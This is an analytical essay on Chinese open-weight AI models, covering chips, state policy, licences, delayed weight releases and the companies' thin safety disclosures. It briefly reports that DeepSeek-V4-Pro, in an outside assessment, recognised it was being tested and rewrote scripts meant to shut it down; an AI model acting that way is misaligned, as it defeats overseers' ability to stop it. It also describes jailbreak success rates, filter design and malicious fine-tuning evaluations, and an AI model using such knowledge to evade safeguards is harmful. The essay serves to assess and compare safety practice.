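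Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, noted that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models, as Cursor did with Kimi. This isn't equivalent to the borrowing Chinese companies are accused of, because DeepSeek's licence allows anyone to build on its models and even distill them, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid much of what the Chinese companies are alleged to have done.

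### Do open models help Chinese chips?

Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, so buyers of Chinese chips have often had to rewrite that software before they could use the chips. In 2024 Liang blamed this on the lack of a technical community. He said Nvidia's lead was the work of a whole Western industry that could see the next generation of technology coming, while Chinese chip makers had only second-hand information.

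By May 2026, Liang Wenfeng was more optimistic. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, quote him from a leaked transcript as saying that Chinese chips had a "historic opportunity" because Nvidia's software advantage was quickly collapsing. They report that one of DeepSeek's investors vouched for the transcript, but DeepSeek did not reply to them.

Liang attributed the change to AI's ability to write code, which greatly reduces the work of building software for a new chip. That doesn't depend on open weights. He described buying the chips as part of DeepSeek's own contribution. Huawei had allocated it 16,000 Ascend 950 processors, and ChinaTalk reports that he gave support for Chinese hardware as the main reason for buying them. He said larger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) reports that DeepSeek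 was also helping to develop TileLang, a programming tool that makes it easier to adapt a model to different chips.

Published weights can still help in a way Liang didn't stress. They let anyone start adapting a model to a new chip without its owner's cooperation, which a closed model would require. Yicai's *Hard-Tech AI Leaders Post Earnings Beat* (2026) reports that, according to Zhou Yuan of the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads, customers announced they had DeepSeek V4 working on the company's chips before the company had adapted the model itself. This is one company's anecdote, but it shows outsiders doing work that would otherwise have fallen to DeepSeek or the chip maker.

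Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, also expects an increasingly open-source environment to benefit China, according to Fortune (2025). Huawei sells chips, so it gains whenever a popular model runs well on them.

However, software may no longer be the main problem. Extracts published as 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) quote Liang as saying that the ecosystem for Chinese chips is fine and production capacity is the bottleneck. He estimated that training a model as large as the world's biggest would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, or 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. DeepSeek's allocation was 8 percent of the Huawei figure. Publishing weights can increase demand for Chinese chips, but it can't speed up their production.

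### AI for poorer countries

Xinhua and People's Daily both say that open models give developing countries affordable access to advanced AI. Xinhua says this will help close a global "intelligence gap", whereas closed Western models let a few companies and countries monopolise AI's benefits and risks.

The companies' own statements about access are less political. Liang did not present access as a national mission when he spoke of affordable AI, nor did Lin Junyang when he explained why Qwen was trained to handle Urdu. But Alibaba executives have taken part when state media presented it that way. Two Alibaba Cloud executives joined a discussion on the state broadcaster CCTV in which, according to Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, the guests agreed that Chinese open models were becoming a shared technical foundation.

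Some of the evidence in state media is about price rather than openness. Xinhua notes that K3's API costs a third as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Moonshot could charge the same price for a closed model. Xinhua's examples of countries adopting Chinese models are not very poor. Singapore is among the richest in the world, and Malaysia, which announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek, is middle-income. The poorest countries have few servers that could run K3, so they would have to use a smaller model or pay someone abroad to host a large one.

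A government that uses an open-weight model can keep its data at home, adapt the model to local languages without asking permission, and go on using its copy if the developer raises its prices or stops serving the country. A low price alone can't provide these benefits, and unlike prestige or chip sales, they go to people outside China.

Access also spreads risks, since a small country's health ministry and a criminal group can download the same weights. Xinhua complains that a few companies monopolise AI's risks but doesn't explain why it would be better for more people to hold them. A statement issued at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 called for "responsible" efforts to build an open ecosystem, but Xinhua doesn't explain in its account how a developer should decide whether a release is responsible.

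### What Beijing has said and done

The Chinese government was interested in open source before any of these models existed. In the early 2000s it supported Red Flag Linux, a Chinese operating system meant to limit the country's dependence on Microsoft Windows. The industry ministry later chose Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, as the national alternative to GitHub, an American site that China has struggled to censor. ChinaTalk also describes a 2018 white paper on open-source AI, since deleted, that called for funding, common standards and stronger security reviews. One plan for 2021 to 2025 aimed to create two or three open-source communities with international influence.

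These plans were mostly about software. When they mentioned AI, they called for open-source frameworks, the programming tools developers use to build models. That is different from asking companies to give away finished models.

After R1, the government praised openness more directly. An early official statement called open source DeepSeek's greatest strength and said that what was good for China could be good for the world. At his first appearance at the Shanghai conference, in 2026, Xi Jinping promised support for open-source models and called AI an "international public good", according to Lim and Wen's *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (2026). He also warned that unequal access to AI could cause "new historical injustices".

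China used the conference to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish. Many analysts see it as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. China also promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, AI cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training places amount to 1,000 a year, so downloadable models will probably reach far more people than the official programmes.

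State money has come late and in small amounts, at least for DeepSeek. Sinocism (2026) lists 1 billion yuan from a national AI investment fund in a round of more than 50 billion, or less than 2 percent. Liang himself put in twenty times as much. Explaining to the investors why DeepSeek had to earn money, he said that the government "won't give me a single cent". That was not quite literally true, since a state fund was buying shares in the same round, but the fund's share was small enough to support his point.

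The government may also limit openness. Leaders of Chinese AI labs said in July that they had felt no official pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. But press reports at the time indicated that Beijing was considering restrictions on exporting the most advanced models.

### Did the state or the companies choose openness?

Alibaba and DeepSeek were publishing models in 2023, well before Xi made open AI part of his diplomacy, which suggests that the companies chose openness first. DeepSeek was then a little-known laboratory funded by a hedge fund. ChinaTalk argued that DeepSeek couldn't be a government front because it behaved so differently from industries the state supports, and thought it had probably published its models because it sincerely believed in an open research community.

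Other Chinese companies felt free to disagree, which suggests that the government had not ordered companies to publish their best models. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, called open source "a kind of IQ tax" and said a sensible customer should always choose a closed model. ByteDance has published some open-weight models but kept its flagship Doubao models closed. Lim and Wen also write that the contrast between open Chinese models and closed American ones is "not necessarily by geopolitical design", though it suits Xi's message.

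The companies' and the government's interests have since grown closer. Moonshot launched K3 on the day the Shanghai conference opened, which gave the company a large audience and the government an impressive Chinese product to show foreign guests. In ChinaTalk's view, Liang has somewhat settled into the role of national champion and sees value in working with Beijing on technological independence, but doesn't want to look like part of the state. The government's long-standing support for open source may also have made the companies' decisions easier, even if it didn't cause them.

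Openness therefore looks more like state strategy in 2026 than it did in 2023. The companies had their own commercial and professional reasons for releasing open models, and the government later found that these models served its purposes.

### Influence and censorship

Critics care less about who had the idea than about what the models do for China's influence. Lim and Wen argue that AI diplomacy will help determine whose technology the world uses, who sets the rules and who gains leverage over countries that depend on it. Some Chinese commentary adds to this worry. Before the Shanghai conference, a CCTV-affiliated social media account wrote that China wanted to explore "another order" built around an open-source AI ecosystem.

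China could also gain influence through the models' answers. Developers train their models under Chinese content rules, and a foreign company that builds on one may unknowingly pass on its refusals to discuss certain topics. When a ChinaTalk writer gave R1 an article about DeepSeek and the future of open source in China, the model first replied that it hadn't yet learned how to think about such questions. It's unclear whether that refusal came from the weights or from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, which wouldn't affect copies of the model hosted elsewhere.

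Defenders of open weights reply that anyone can inspect and retrain the model, and this does make the problem easier to find and fix. Researchers can ask a downloaded model as many sensitive questions as they like, and nobody in China can monitor them or change the answers during testing. AI Singapore's work on Qwen shows that a government programme can afford to retrain a Chinese model for its own languages. Users of closed Chinese or American models have to accept whatever the owners decide.

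But the weights are unlabelled numbers, so people inspect a model mostly by asking it questions, and testers can miss a bias they don't think to look for. Retraining also takes money and skill. AI Singapore had both and used them mainly to improve the model's performance in Southeast Asian languages, which is a different task from removing political bias. Most developers who download a model to write code or answer customers' questions will probably never check its answers about Taiwan.

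Open weights also give Beijing less leverage over other countries than a closed service would, since it can't switch off a copy already on a server in Kuala Lumpur. It could still stop the next version from leaving China. A country that has built its public services on DeepSeek would then have to keep using an ageing model or switch suppliers.

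## How firm is the commitment to openness?

The companies could also voluntarily stop publishing weights. An open licence gives users lasting rights to a released model but no right to future ones. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were all still publishing weights in late 2026. However, Alibaba kept some of its flagships closed, and both Alibaba and Moonshot had attached new conditions to their largest models.

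### DeepSeek's condition

In 2024 Liang Wenfeng said plainly that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models. He sounded less certain at the investor meeting in May 2026. In the Chinese transcript on Gelonghui, a financial website, he says DeepSeek will keep publishing and that its strongest model "可能" (anything from "may" to "probably") will be open too. But Liang uses the word constantly in the transcript, often as filler, so it is weak evidence that he was preparing to change course.

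He said openness doesn't conflict with business as long as DeepSeek keeps to its roughly sixfold profit on hardware, which he expected to fall to fourfold or threefold. If DeepSeek's owners ever demanded much higher margins, openness would become expensive, because other companies hosting its models could undercut its prices.

DeepSeek's behaviour has been more consistent than its founder's wording. It released V2 and V3 under its own licence but has used the MIT licence for every model since R1, according to ChinaTalk. In October 2026, when some hosting companies were selling V4-Pro for less than DeepSeek charged, it published an updated V4.1-Flash and the software it uses to run its models cheaply. This is the best evidence that DeepSeek will accept a commercial cost, although it loses less when customers go elsewhere because it is short of chips.

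Liang's own example is weaker because DeepSeek had little to lose if its chatbot users left. In 2025 people asked him whether Tencent, which has far more traffic, could put DeepSeek's model in its own apps and draw those users away. He told the investors that this hadn't happened, but he also called the chatbot purely a cost for now and said DeepSeek had at one point not wanted to keep supporting its users. Fortune (2026) reported that Tencent has since invested in DeepSeek. Tencent can run the published models without paying for them, so at least one shareholder has a reason to prefer openness.

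DeepSeek's research plans may pose a harder test of its commitment to openness. In the translation from The Lowdown, Liang says DeepSeek's models are meant first to help DeepSeek itself build the next version faster. He also says that only time and cost separate AI companies. Publishing a model that greatly speeds up AI research would save DeepSeek's rivals time as well. Liang didn't say whether he would publish such a model.

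### Which Qwen flagships were open?

Alibaba has switched between open and closed flagships since early 2025. The table shows the largest open model of each generation alongside the Max models, which are Alibaba's most capable.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | API only |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, 235B | Published |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | API only |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5, 397B | Published |
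| 2026, before August | Qwen3.7-Max | API only |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4T | Published without some features |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | API only |
| December 2026 | Qwen4, 35B | Published |

Alibaba has said little about why it kept the other Max models closed. The newsletter Interconnected suggests that Alibaba hoped to earn some revenue and get users accustomed to its cloud. That fits the company's general business argument, but it is an outsider's interpretation. The Qwen team announced Qwen3.8-Max as the first open Max-class model without explaining what had changed.

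It was not certain that Alibaba would publish the Qwen3.8-Max weights it had promised on 3 August. noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* noted that Moonshot had named an exact date for K3, but used "if" when discussing the arrival of Alibaba's weights. The weights were available by 17 August, when eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reported their release and said that the smaller 27B model had come out the previous Friday.

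However, the downloadable flagship does less than the one Alibaba sells. It accepts only text and always reasons step by step. The paid version also accepts images, can answer without that reasoning and includes built-in tools. By default, it handles up to a million tokens, about four times the download's default. The Qwen download page labels its test scores "Qwen3.8-Max", the name of the paid version, and recommends using the API. DeepSeek, by contrast, says it publishes the same model it serves.

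The flagship's licence is also stricter. According to eWeek, a company needs a separate licence to run a "model as a service" business or an "AI work assistant" if its total revenue exceeds $50 million over any 12 months. The requirement doesn't cover internal use or certain single-purpose tools. Alibaba released the 27B model under Apache 2.0, which has no such limit.

eWeek argues that developers who start with the 27B model will inevitably hit the $50 million limit as they grow, and then have to pay Alibaba. This is too strong. A hospital group with billions in revenue could run the flagship for its own staff without a separate licence, and a growing start-up could stay on the 27B model. But the clause does reach some companies that build products on Qwen, the developers that Alibaba says it wants to attract.

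### How Moonshot's licence changed

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue had to display "Kimi K2" prominently. The K2.5 licence kept the condition but changed the name to "Kimi K2.5".

The K3 licence adds a requirement that large hosting companies sign a separate agreement "before using the Software or its derivative works for any commercial purpose", in the wording Willison quotes. Both licences use a figure of $20 million, but K2's applied to one product's monthly revenue and K3's applies to a whole group's annual revenue.

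A hosting company that earns $3 million a month from 50,000 customers, including $500,000 from a Kimi model, would be far below both limits in the K2 licence, so it could sell access without displaying the name or contacting Moonshot. Under the K3 licence, its $36 million a year would be well over the limit, and it would need an agreement before selling any access. If Moonshot asked for 30 percent of the Kimi revenue, the host would pay $150,000 a month.

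Read literally, the clause covers more than hosting. Revenue from any part of the group counts, and the company must reach an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A retailer that also owned a small model-hosting business might therefore need Moonshot's permission to use K3 in its shops. A retailer of the same size with no hosting business would not need permission, although Interconnected reports that K3's licence keeps a display requirement similar to K2's.

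Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The Chinese company Chinasoft International said in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot, according to Outlook Business. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, citing Reuters, described early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google that had not produced a deal and could still fail.

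Moonshot may not enforce its terms strictly. Cursor launched Composer 2 without telling users that it was built on K2.5. If Cursor was earning more than $20 million a month, which seems likely for a product with over a million daily users, the standard licence required it to display the model's name. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and didn't say whether the authorised partnership with Fireworks waived the display clause.

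The need for a contract also makes K3 easier for the US government to restrict than K2, whose American hosts had no contract that Washington could target. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading open weights as an exempt transfer of information. Interconnected points out that a revenue-sharing contract looks much more like a business transaction, which the Commerce Department could try to block on national security grounds. Sanctions on Moonshot would also make such a contract illegal.

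Moonshot released K3.1 Pro under its own licence too, rather than returning to the modified MIT terms of K2. TechNode describes the model as available for independent deployment, but large hosting providers can't assume they may sell access to it.

### The wait between launch and release

Moonshot used to publish its weights at launch. Willison (2026), *13 posts tagged “kimi”*, describes K2, K2 Thinking and K2.5 as available to download on the day they came out. With K3, Moonshot opened the API on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, a gap of 11 days. For K3.1 Pro, it opened the API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. Alibaba's gap for Qwen3.8-Max was two weeks at most.

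The developer is the only seller during the gap, when interest in the model is highest. This is probably the main reason for the gap, though none of the companies has said so. Other hosts may also need a few days to prepare for such a large model.

None of the three appears to have said that it uses the time for safety testing. In its launch materials for K3, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Moonshot promised the weights by a fixed date and left further details of the model's design, training and evaluation for a later technical report. If a release depended on test results, the company would have good reason to say so when it gave the date, though it could still postpone the release afterward.

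A staged release could still help with safety. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the company can watch how people try to misuse it, fix the problems it finds, and cancel the release of the weights if a problem is serious. Eleven days is a short time to do this, especially for a company that was struggling to serve its customers.

### What could make them stop?

Moonshot's reasons for openness could weaken as it succeeds. Interconnected writes that Moonshot opened its later models because its first, closed one attracted little interest. By July 2026, K3 was on the front page of the New York Times, and Moonshot was preparing to become a listed company, with shareholders who would want a return on its training costs. Now that it is famous, it has less need to give models away for publicity. But it still doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone, and it published K3.1 Pro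 after its revenue had grown sharply. So far it has met its need for money by charging companies that host its models, which lets it keep publishing them.

Alibaba has public shareholders and already keeps flagship models closed when it chooses. It could keep its next Max model private without breaking a promise.

DeepSeek is better protected from investors, because Liang controls the company and most of the outsiders have no votes. ChinaTalk reported that he also delayed plans for a stock listing after the transcript leaked. His control means that DeepSeek's openness depends heavily on his views. However, he told the investors that he can push a decision through only when his staff broadly agree with it. If they are as proud of openness as he says, that would make a reversal harder. All three companies would have to comply if Beijing restricted exports of advanced models.

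A dangerous capability could also be a reason to stop releasing weights, and Moonshot had to consider this with K3.1 Pro. It said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release wouldn't go beyond what freely available models could already do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from Moonshot's own test of how well models exploit real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, the released version of K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent, and a version trained with the material left in solved 90.5 percent. Removing the material therefore reduced the improvement over K3 by about a sixth.

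Moonshot scored DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at 85.7 percent on the same test, which would mean that K3.1 Pro was not the most dangerous open model. But Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that an outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, gave K3.1 Pro 64 percent on its index of cybersecurity skills and the October version of V4.1-Flash 57 percent. The tests measure different things, but whether a reader accepts Moonshot's claim to have stayed within existing limits depends on which test they trust. Moonshot still released the weights after Artificial Analysis published its scores.

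Neither Moonshot nor Alibaba appears to have published a threshold beyond which it would withhold weights. Moonshot reduced one skill in one model but did not commit to doing so again. DeepSeek has come closest with its December 2026 policy of comparing each new model with the strongest open one available. This limit is relative and rises whenever anyone releases a more capable open model. If Moonshot and DeepSeek measure their models against each other's, each release can make the next one easier to justify.

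## What do the release documents say about safety?

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot usually publish a technical report with a major model, explaining how they built it and how it scored on tests. Many American developers also publish a system card, which covers a model's risks and safeguards. The Chinese companies' reports contain far less about safety than about performance. DeepSeek's account of R1's safety appears to be the fullest, and it came out eight months after the model's weights.

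### How DeepSeek tested R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025. The peer-reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September and included about ten pages of safety tests. *Nature* reported that the researchers had added safety information in response to reviewers' comments.

DeepSeek did at least part of this testing after it released R1. It took some scores from a public website in April 2025, and it compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched in February. Those results can't have informed the decision to publish the weights, though DeepSeek may have run other tests beforehand.

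DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid harmful answers and put a filter around the version it hosts. For the training, it built a scoring model from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used scores of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because it found that a model trained on them for longer may learn to exploit the scoring model instead of improving.

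The filter first checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question, R1's answer and 11 written standards to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which checks whether the answer breaks any of the standards. A harmful question that avoids all the keywords never reaches V3. The standards cover weapons, drugs and hacking, but also profanity, local policies and predictions of stock market crashes. DeepSeek printed the standards but not the keywords, and recommended that other companies hosting R1 build a similar filter.

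To test the model, DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek checked a sample by hand and found that the labels matched human judgement more than 95 percent of the time. For the jailbreak test, it combined the questions at random with 2,232 prompts meant to get around a model's training. The table shows the percentage of answers labelled unsafe.

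| Model | Direct questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |

### R1 without the filter

Jailbreaks worked on R1 about 86 percent of the time without the service's filter, which the downloadable model does not include. With the filter, they worked about 4 percent of the time, in large part because the service refused 87 percent of the jailbreak requests.

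DeepSeek concluded that R1 itself was moderately safe, comparable to GPT-4o. That conclusion is fair for direct questions, but with jailbreaks R1 was nearly three times as likely as GPT-4o to give an unsafe answer. Part of the gap may come from OpenAI's filters, since DeepSeek tested other companies' models with whatever protection their services added.

DeepSeek similarly said that open models do badly against jailbreaks because copies people run themselves lack a filter. But this can't explain R1's result, because V3 without a filter gave unsafe answers only 36 percent of the time. DeepSeek built both models from the same base, so the difference probably comes from R1's later training in reasoning.

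Guo and colleagues also overstate how well R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour, on which they wrote that it performs "exceptionally well". R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6 percent of these questions with the filter, a lower rate than Claude or o1, but to 28.9 percent without it, the highest rate of any model they tested.

DeepSeek also reported results from six publicly available safety tests. R1 averaged 95 percent with the filter, slightly above Claude, and 85.9 percent without it. The whole difference comes from HarmBench, the only test for which DeepSeek gave separate scores: 89.3 percent with the filter and 35 percent without it.

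DeepSeek attributed R1's low HarmBench score to copyright, giving the example of R1 writing out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked. That failure is fairly harmless, but only 100 of HarmBench's 400 text requests concern copyright. If DeepSeek used the full set, copyright failures could account for at most 25 of the 65 points R1 lost.

R1 did better in a test of 50 languages. Without the filter, it scored 74.2 percent overall, close to GPT-4o's 75.2, and at least 60 in every language. The test is useful because people use R1 around the world, and safety training in Chinese and English may not carry over to other languages.

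### What the R1 tests left out

In its ethics statement, DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans easier to carry out. It also acknowledged that people can fine-tune a public model to weaken its protections. These are the main reasons to worry about publishing the weights, but the tests did not measure either danger.

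The safety tests in the R1 paper measure how often R1 answers harmful questions, not how much its answers would help someone cause harm. On such tests, a model that readily gives useless instructions for making a nerve agent would score worse than one that could give correct instructions but usually refuses. The second model is more dangerous if someone can remove the refusals. Tests of dangerous capability directly measure what a model can do, for example by asking it to exploit a real software flaw or correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure. The paper's safety tests include no such tests for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons.

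DeepSeek didn't report a fine-tuning test either, although it could easily have trained R1 on a few hundred harmful questions with full answers and then repeated the 1,120-question test.

The safety results also cover only R1 and V3. In January 2025 DeepSeek had also released R1-Zero, an experimental version rewarded only for correct answers in the right format, and six smaller models distilled from R1. The smaller models, which are the ones an ordinary person can run at home, may have inherited some of R1's refusals, but the paper gives no safety figures for them.

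### DeepSeek-V4 and an outside assessment

DeepSeek did not repeat the R1 paper's approach to safety in its technical report on V4. The report's table of contents has no heading on safety, and its sections on training and evaluation describe no safety tests. It reports results in mathematics, programming, search and Chinese writing. The limitations it discusses are the model's complicated design and DeepSeek's incomplete understanding of two techniques that kept the training stable.

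Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) supplied the missing tests in November 2026, more than three months after DeepSeek released that version of V4-Pro on 13 August. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings. These are good terms, but Concordia sells advice to AI companies, so it still has some reason to keep its customers happy.

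Unlike the R1 paper, the assessment measures dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI found that V4-Pro can help people find and exploit software flaws but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model did better than the human comparison group on some biology tests, and Concordia thought it might help people troubleshoot laboratory experiments or interpret DNA sequences. It had extensive chemistry knowledge but wasn't the strongest of the models tested at advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds.

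Concordia compared V4-Pro with Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, another Chinese model. V4-Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open model and the best closed one in all five areas tested, including manipulation and loss of control. K3's weights were already public in August, so wherever K3 was more capable, V4-Pro probably added little marginal risk, in that it gave people little dangerous help they couldn't already get.

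V4-Pro's safeguards were weaker than one might expect from its limited capabilities. In Concordia's tests, jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Filters restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. DeepSeek and Concordia used different attacks and scoring, so their results can't show whether V4-Pro resists jailbreaks better than R1 did, but both models depended on filters for much of their protection.

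Some of the findings on loss of control are hard to interpret because V4-Pro often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test, including the one where it rewrote scripts meant to shut it down. It might behave better or worse in real use.

The biggest gap in the assessment is that Concordia tested V4-Pro through an API and did not alter its weights. This is reasonable for a hosted service, but anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. The assessment therefore shows how V4-Pro responds to adversarial prompts, but not what it could do after someone had trained it to help with an attack.

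DeepSeek may be making filters easier to adopt. In November 2026 it listed "model safety" among the services available through its API. If this service works like R1's filter, a hosting company could use it instead of building its own. The hosting company would presumably have to send its users' conversations to DeepSeek, and many people choose open weights to avoid that.

### Alibaba's guard models

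Alibaba has put more visible effort into filters than into reporting the risks of its main models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team gave more than 30 trillion tokens of training text labels that included safety, subject and educational value, and used them to choose and mix its training data. The team doesn't explain in that passage what counted as unsafe or how much unsafe text it removed. The 15 tests it ran on the models before their final training cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and languages, but not safety.

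Later that year the team released Qwen3Guard, a family of small models that classify text as safe or harmful. A company running Qwen, or any other model, can use one to check each question and answer. This gives open-weight users something close to the filters on a hosted service. The smallest version has 0.6 billion parameters, so running it alongside a large model takes little extra computing power.

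Qwen3Guard also has a middle category for controversial text, which its users can treat as either unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A children's education company would probably choose strict mode, while a novelist might prefer loose mode.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that the main version of the filter had the best F1 score on 8 of 14 public tests in English. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. However, the team calculated its average scores using whichever mode did better on each test. Someone using the filter has to pick one mode before knowing what people will type, so the averages overstate how well it would work in practice.

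A guard model protects people only if the operator chooses to run it. It is useful to a bank that wants to stop its chatbot from giving customers harmful answers, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading Qwen and running it without the guard. Publishing the guard model could also help attackers slightly, because they can practise getting past it in private before using the same method against a company that relies on it.

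Outsiders can't tell whether the team used the same safety labels for Qwen3.8-Max, because Alibaba didn't disclose how it trained that model.

### What Moonshot disclosed

Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on K2 includes a short red-teaming comparison in which testers tried to get harmful answers from K2, DeepSeek and Qwen models. Like the R1 tests, it measured whether the models resist harmful requests, not what they could do if someone removed their refusals. This omission is serious because Moonshot also published K2-Base, the version from before the usual refusal training.

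The Decoder reported that Moonshot published K3's technical report and weights together. Nobody outside the company could therefore use the report to object before the release became permanent.

Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro by testing the model's hacking skills and removing training material to reduce them. This appears to be the only time one of the three companies has measured a dangerous capability itself and said it changed a model as a result.

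### What OpenAI published with gpt-oss

Developers can test how a model might be misused before they publish its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025 with a model card and a separate risk study by Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers assumed that someone would try to fine-tune the larger model for harmful uses, so they tried it first themselves, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

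To see how dangerous the model could become in biology, researchers trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it on hacking exercises that require breaking into a system and finding a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered model with other open and closed models.

The altered model did worse in both areas than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its high-risk threshold. Compared with other open models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but the researchers did not think it substantially advanced the frontier. They wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release the model. Outside experts reviewed the method and suggested changes.

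| Document | Safety material | Dangerous capabilities measured |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 report, May 2025 | Safety labels on training text | None in the 15 tests of its base models |
| Kimi K2 report, July 2025 | Short red-teaming comparison | None |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss study, August 2025 | Fine-tuning for harm, with outside review | Biology and cyber |
| R1 paper in *Nature*, September 2025 | Harmful questions and jailbreaks, with and without filter | None |
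| V4 report, 2026 | No safety tests in its evaluation sections | None |
| K3.1 Pro announcement, October 2026 | Removal of training material on cyberattacks | Cyber |
| Concordia AI on V4-Pro, November 2026 | Five types of risk, with and without filters | Biology, chemistry and cyber |

OpenAI's study has weaknesses too. The company set its own risk threshold and judged its own model against it. It also relied partly on a comparison with open models that other developers, including Chinese ones, had already released. If those developers hadn't measured the risks of their releases, nobody had shown that this baseline was safe. And gpt-oss was much less capable than the models of late 2026, which might show greater risk on the same tests.

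Developers can use malicious fine-tuning to assess the danger that DeepSeek described in its ethics statement but did not test. They could also report simpler information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes the success rate of jailbreaks, the effort needed to get around a model's safeguards, and whether the developer repeated its safety tests after distillation. DeepSeek's R1 paper covers jailbreak success rates well, but not the other two items.

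### Have the companies made a case for release?

None of the three developers appears to have published an argument that the benefits of releasing one of its models outweigh the risks. DeepSeek came closest in the R1 paper, where it wrote that open-source sharing helps spread advanced technology but "also introduces potential risks of misuse". It estimated neither the benefit nor the risk and went straight on to its test results.

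DeepSeek could have used some of those results to discuss whether releasing R1 was justified, though not all of them favoured release. When R1 came out, anyone could already download Qwen2.5-72B, which gave unsafe answers to about 30 percent of jailbreak prompts, compared with 86 percent for R1. On that measure, R1 made harmful answers easier to get. DeepSeek could have replied that anyone determined to get harmful answers would have fine-tuned Qwen2.5, or that R1's benefits to researchers outweighed the added risk. The paper doesn't contain the evidence needed to support either argument.

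Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro would not go beyond what free models could already do. This argument addresses marginal risk only for cyberattacks and doesn't discuss benefits. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy covers more types of danger and gives reasons for openness, but it sets out how the company will decide about future models and doesn't justify any release so far. Alibaba's arguments about cloud and access include no estimate of risk.

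### Why is there so little?

A basic safety test doesn't take many people, though a shortage of staff might limit what else the companies can test. Moonshot's engineers have described their team as small, and DeepSeek's is much smaller than Alibaba's. For its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company SK Telecom used only 224 adversarial prompts, some from an event for its own staff. It reported that the attacks succeeded 12.1 percent of the time on its own model and 21.9 percent on Qwen3.5, with both answering without step-by-step reasoning. For the V4 report, DeepSeek surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers about the model's programming and had people compare its work on 30 office tasks with a Claude model's. It could also have included a page on jailbreaks. A shortage of staff better explains the lack of biological and chemical testing, which requires specialists, and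 may be one reason DeepSeek hired Concordia.

The companies may also have run tests that they didn't publish. DeepSeek wrote that it built its 1,120 questions to monitor the safety of its models, so it probably used them on V4. Chinese content rules require some testing before a chatbot opens to the public. If results exist, publishing them would take little work, although poor results could embarrass a company and show attackers where its model is weakest.

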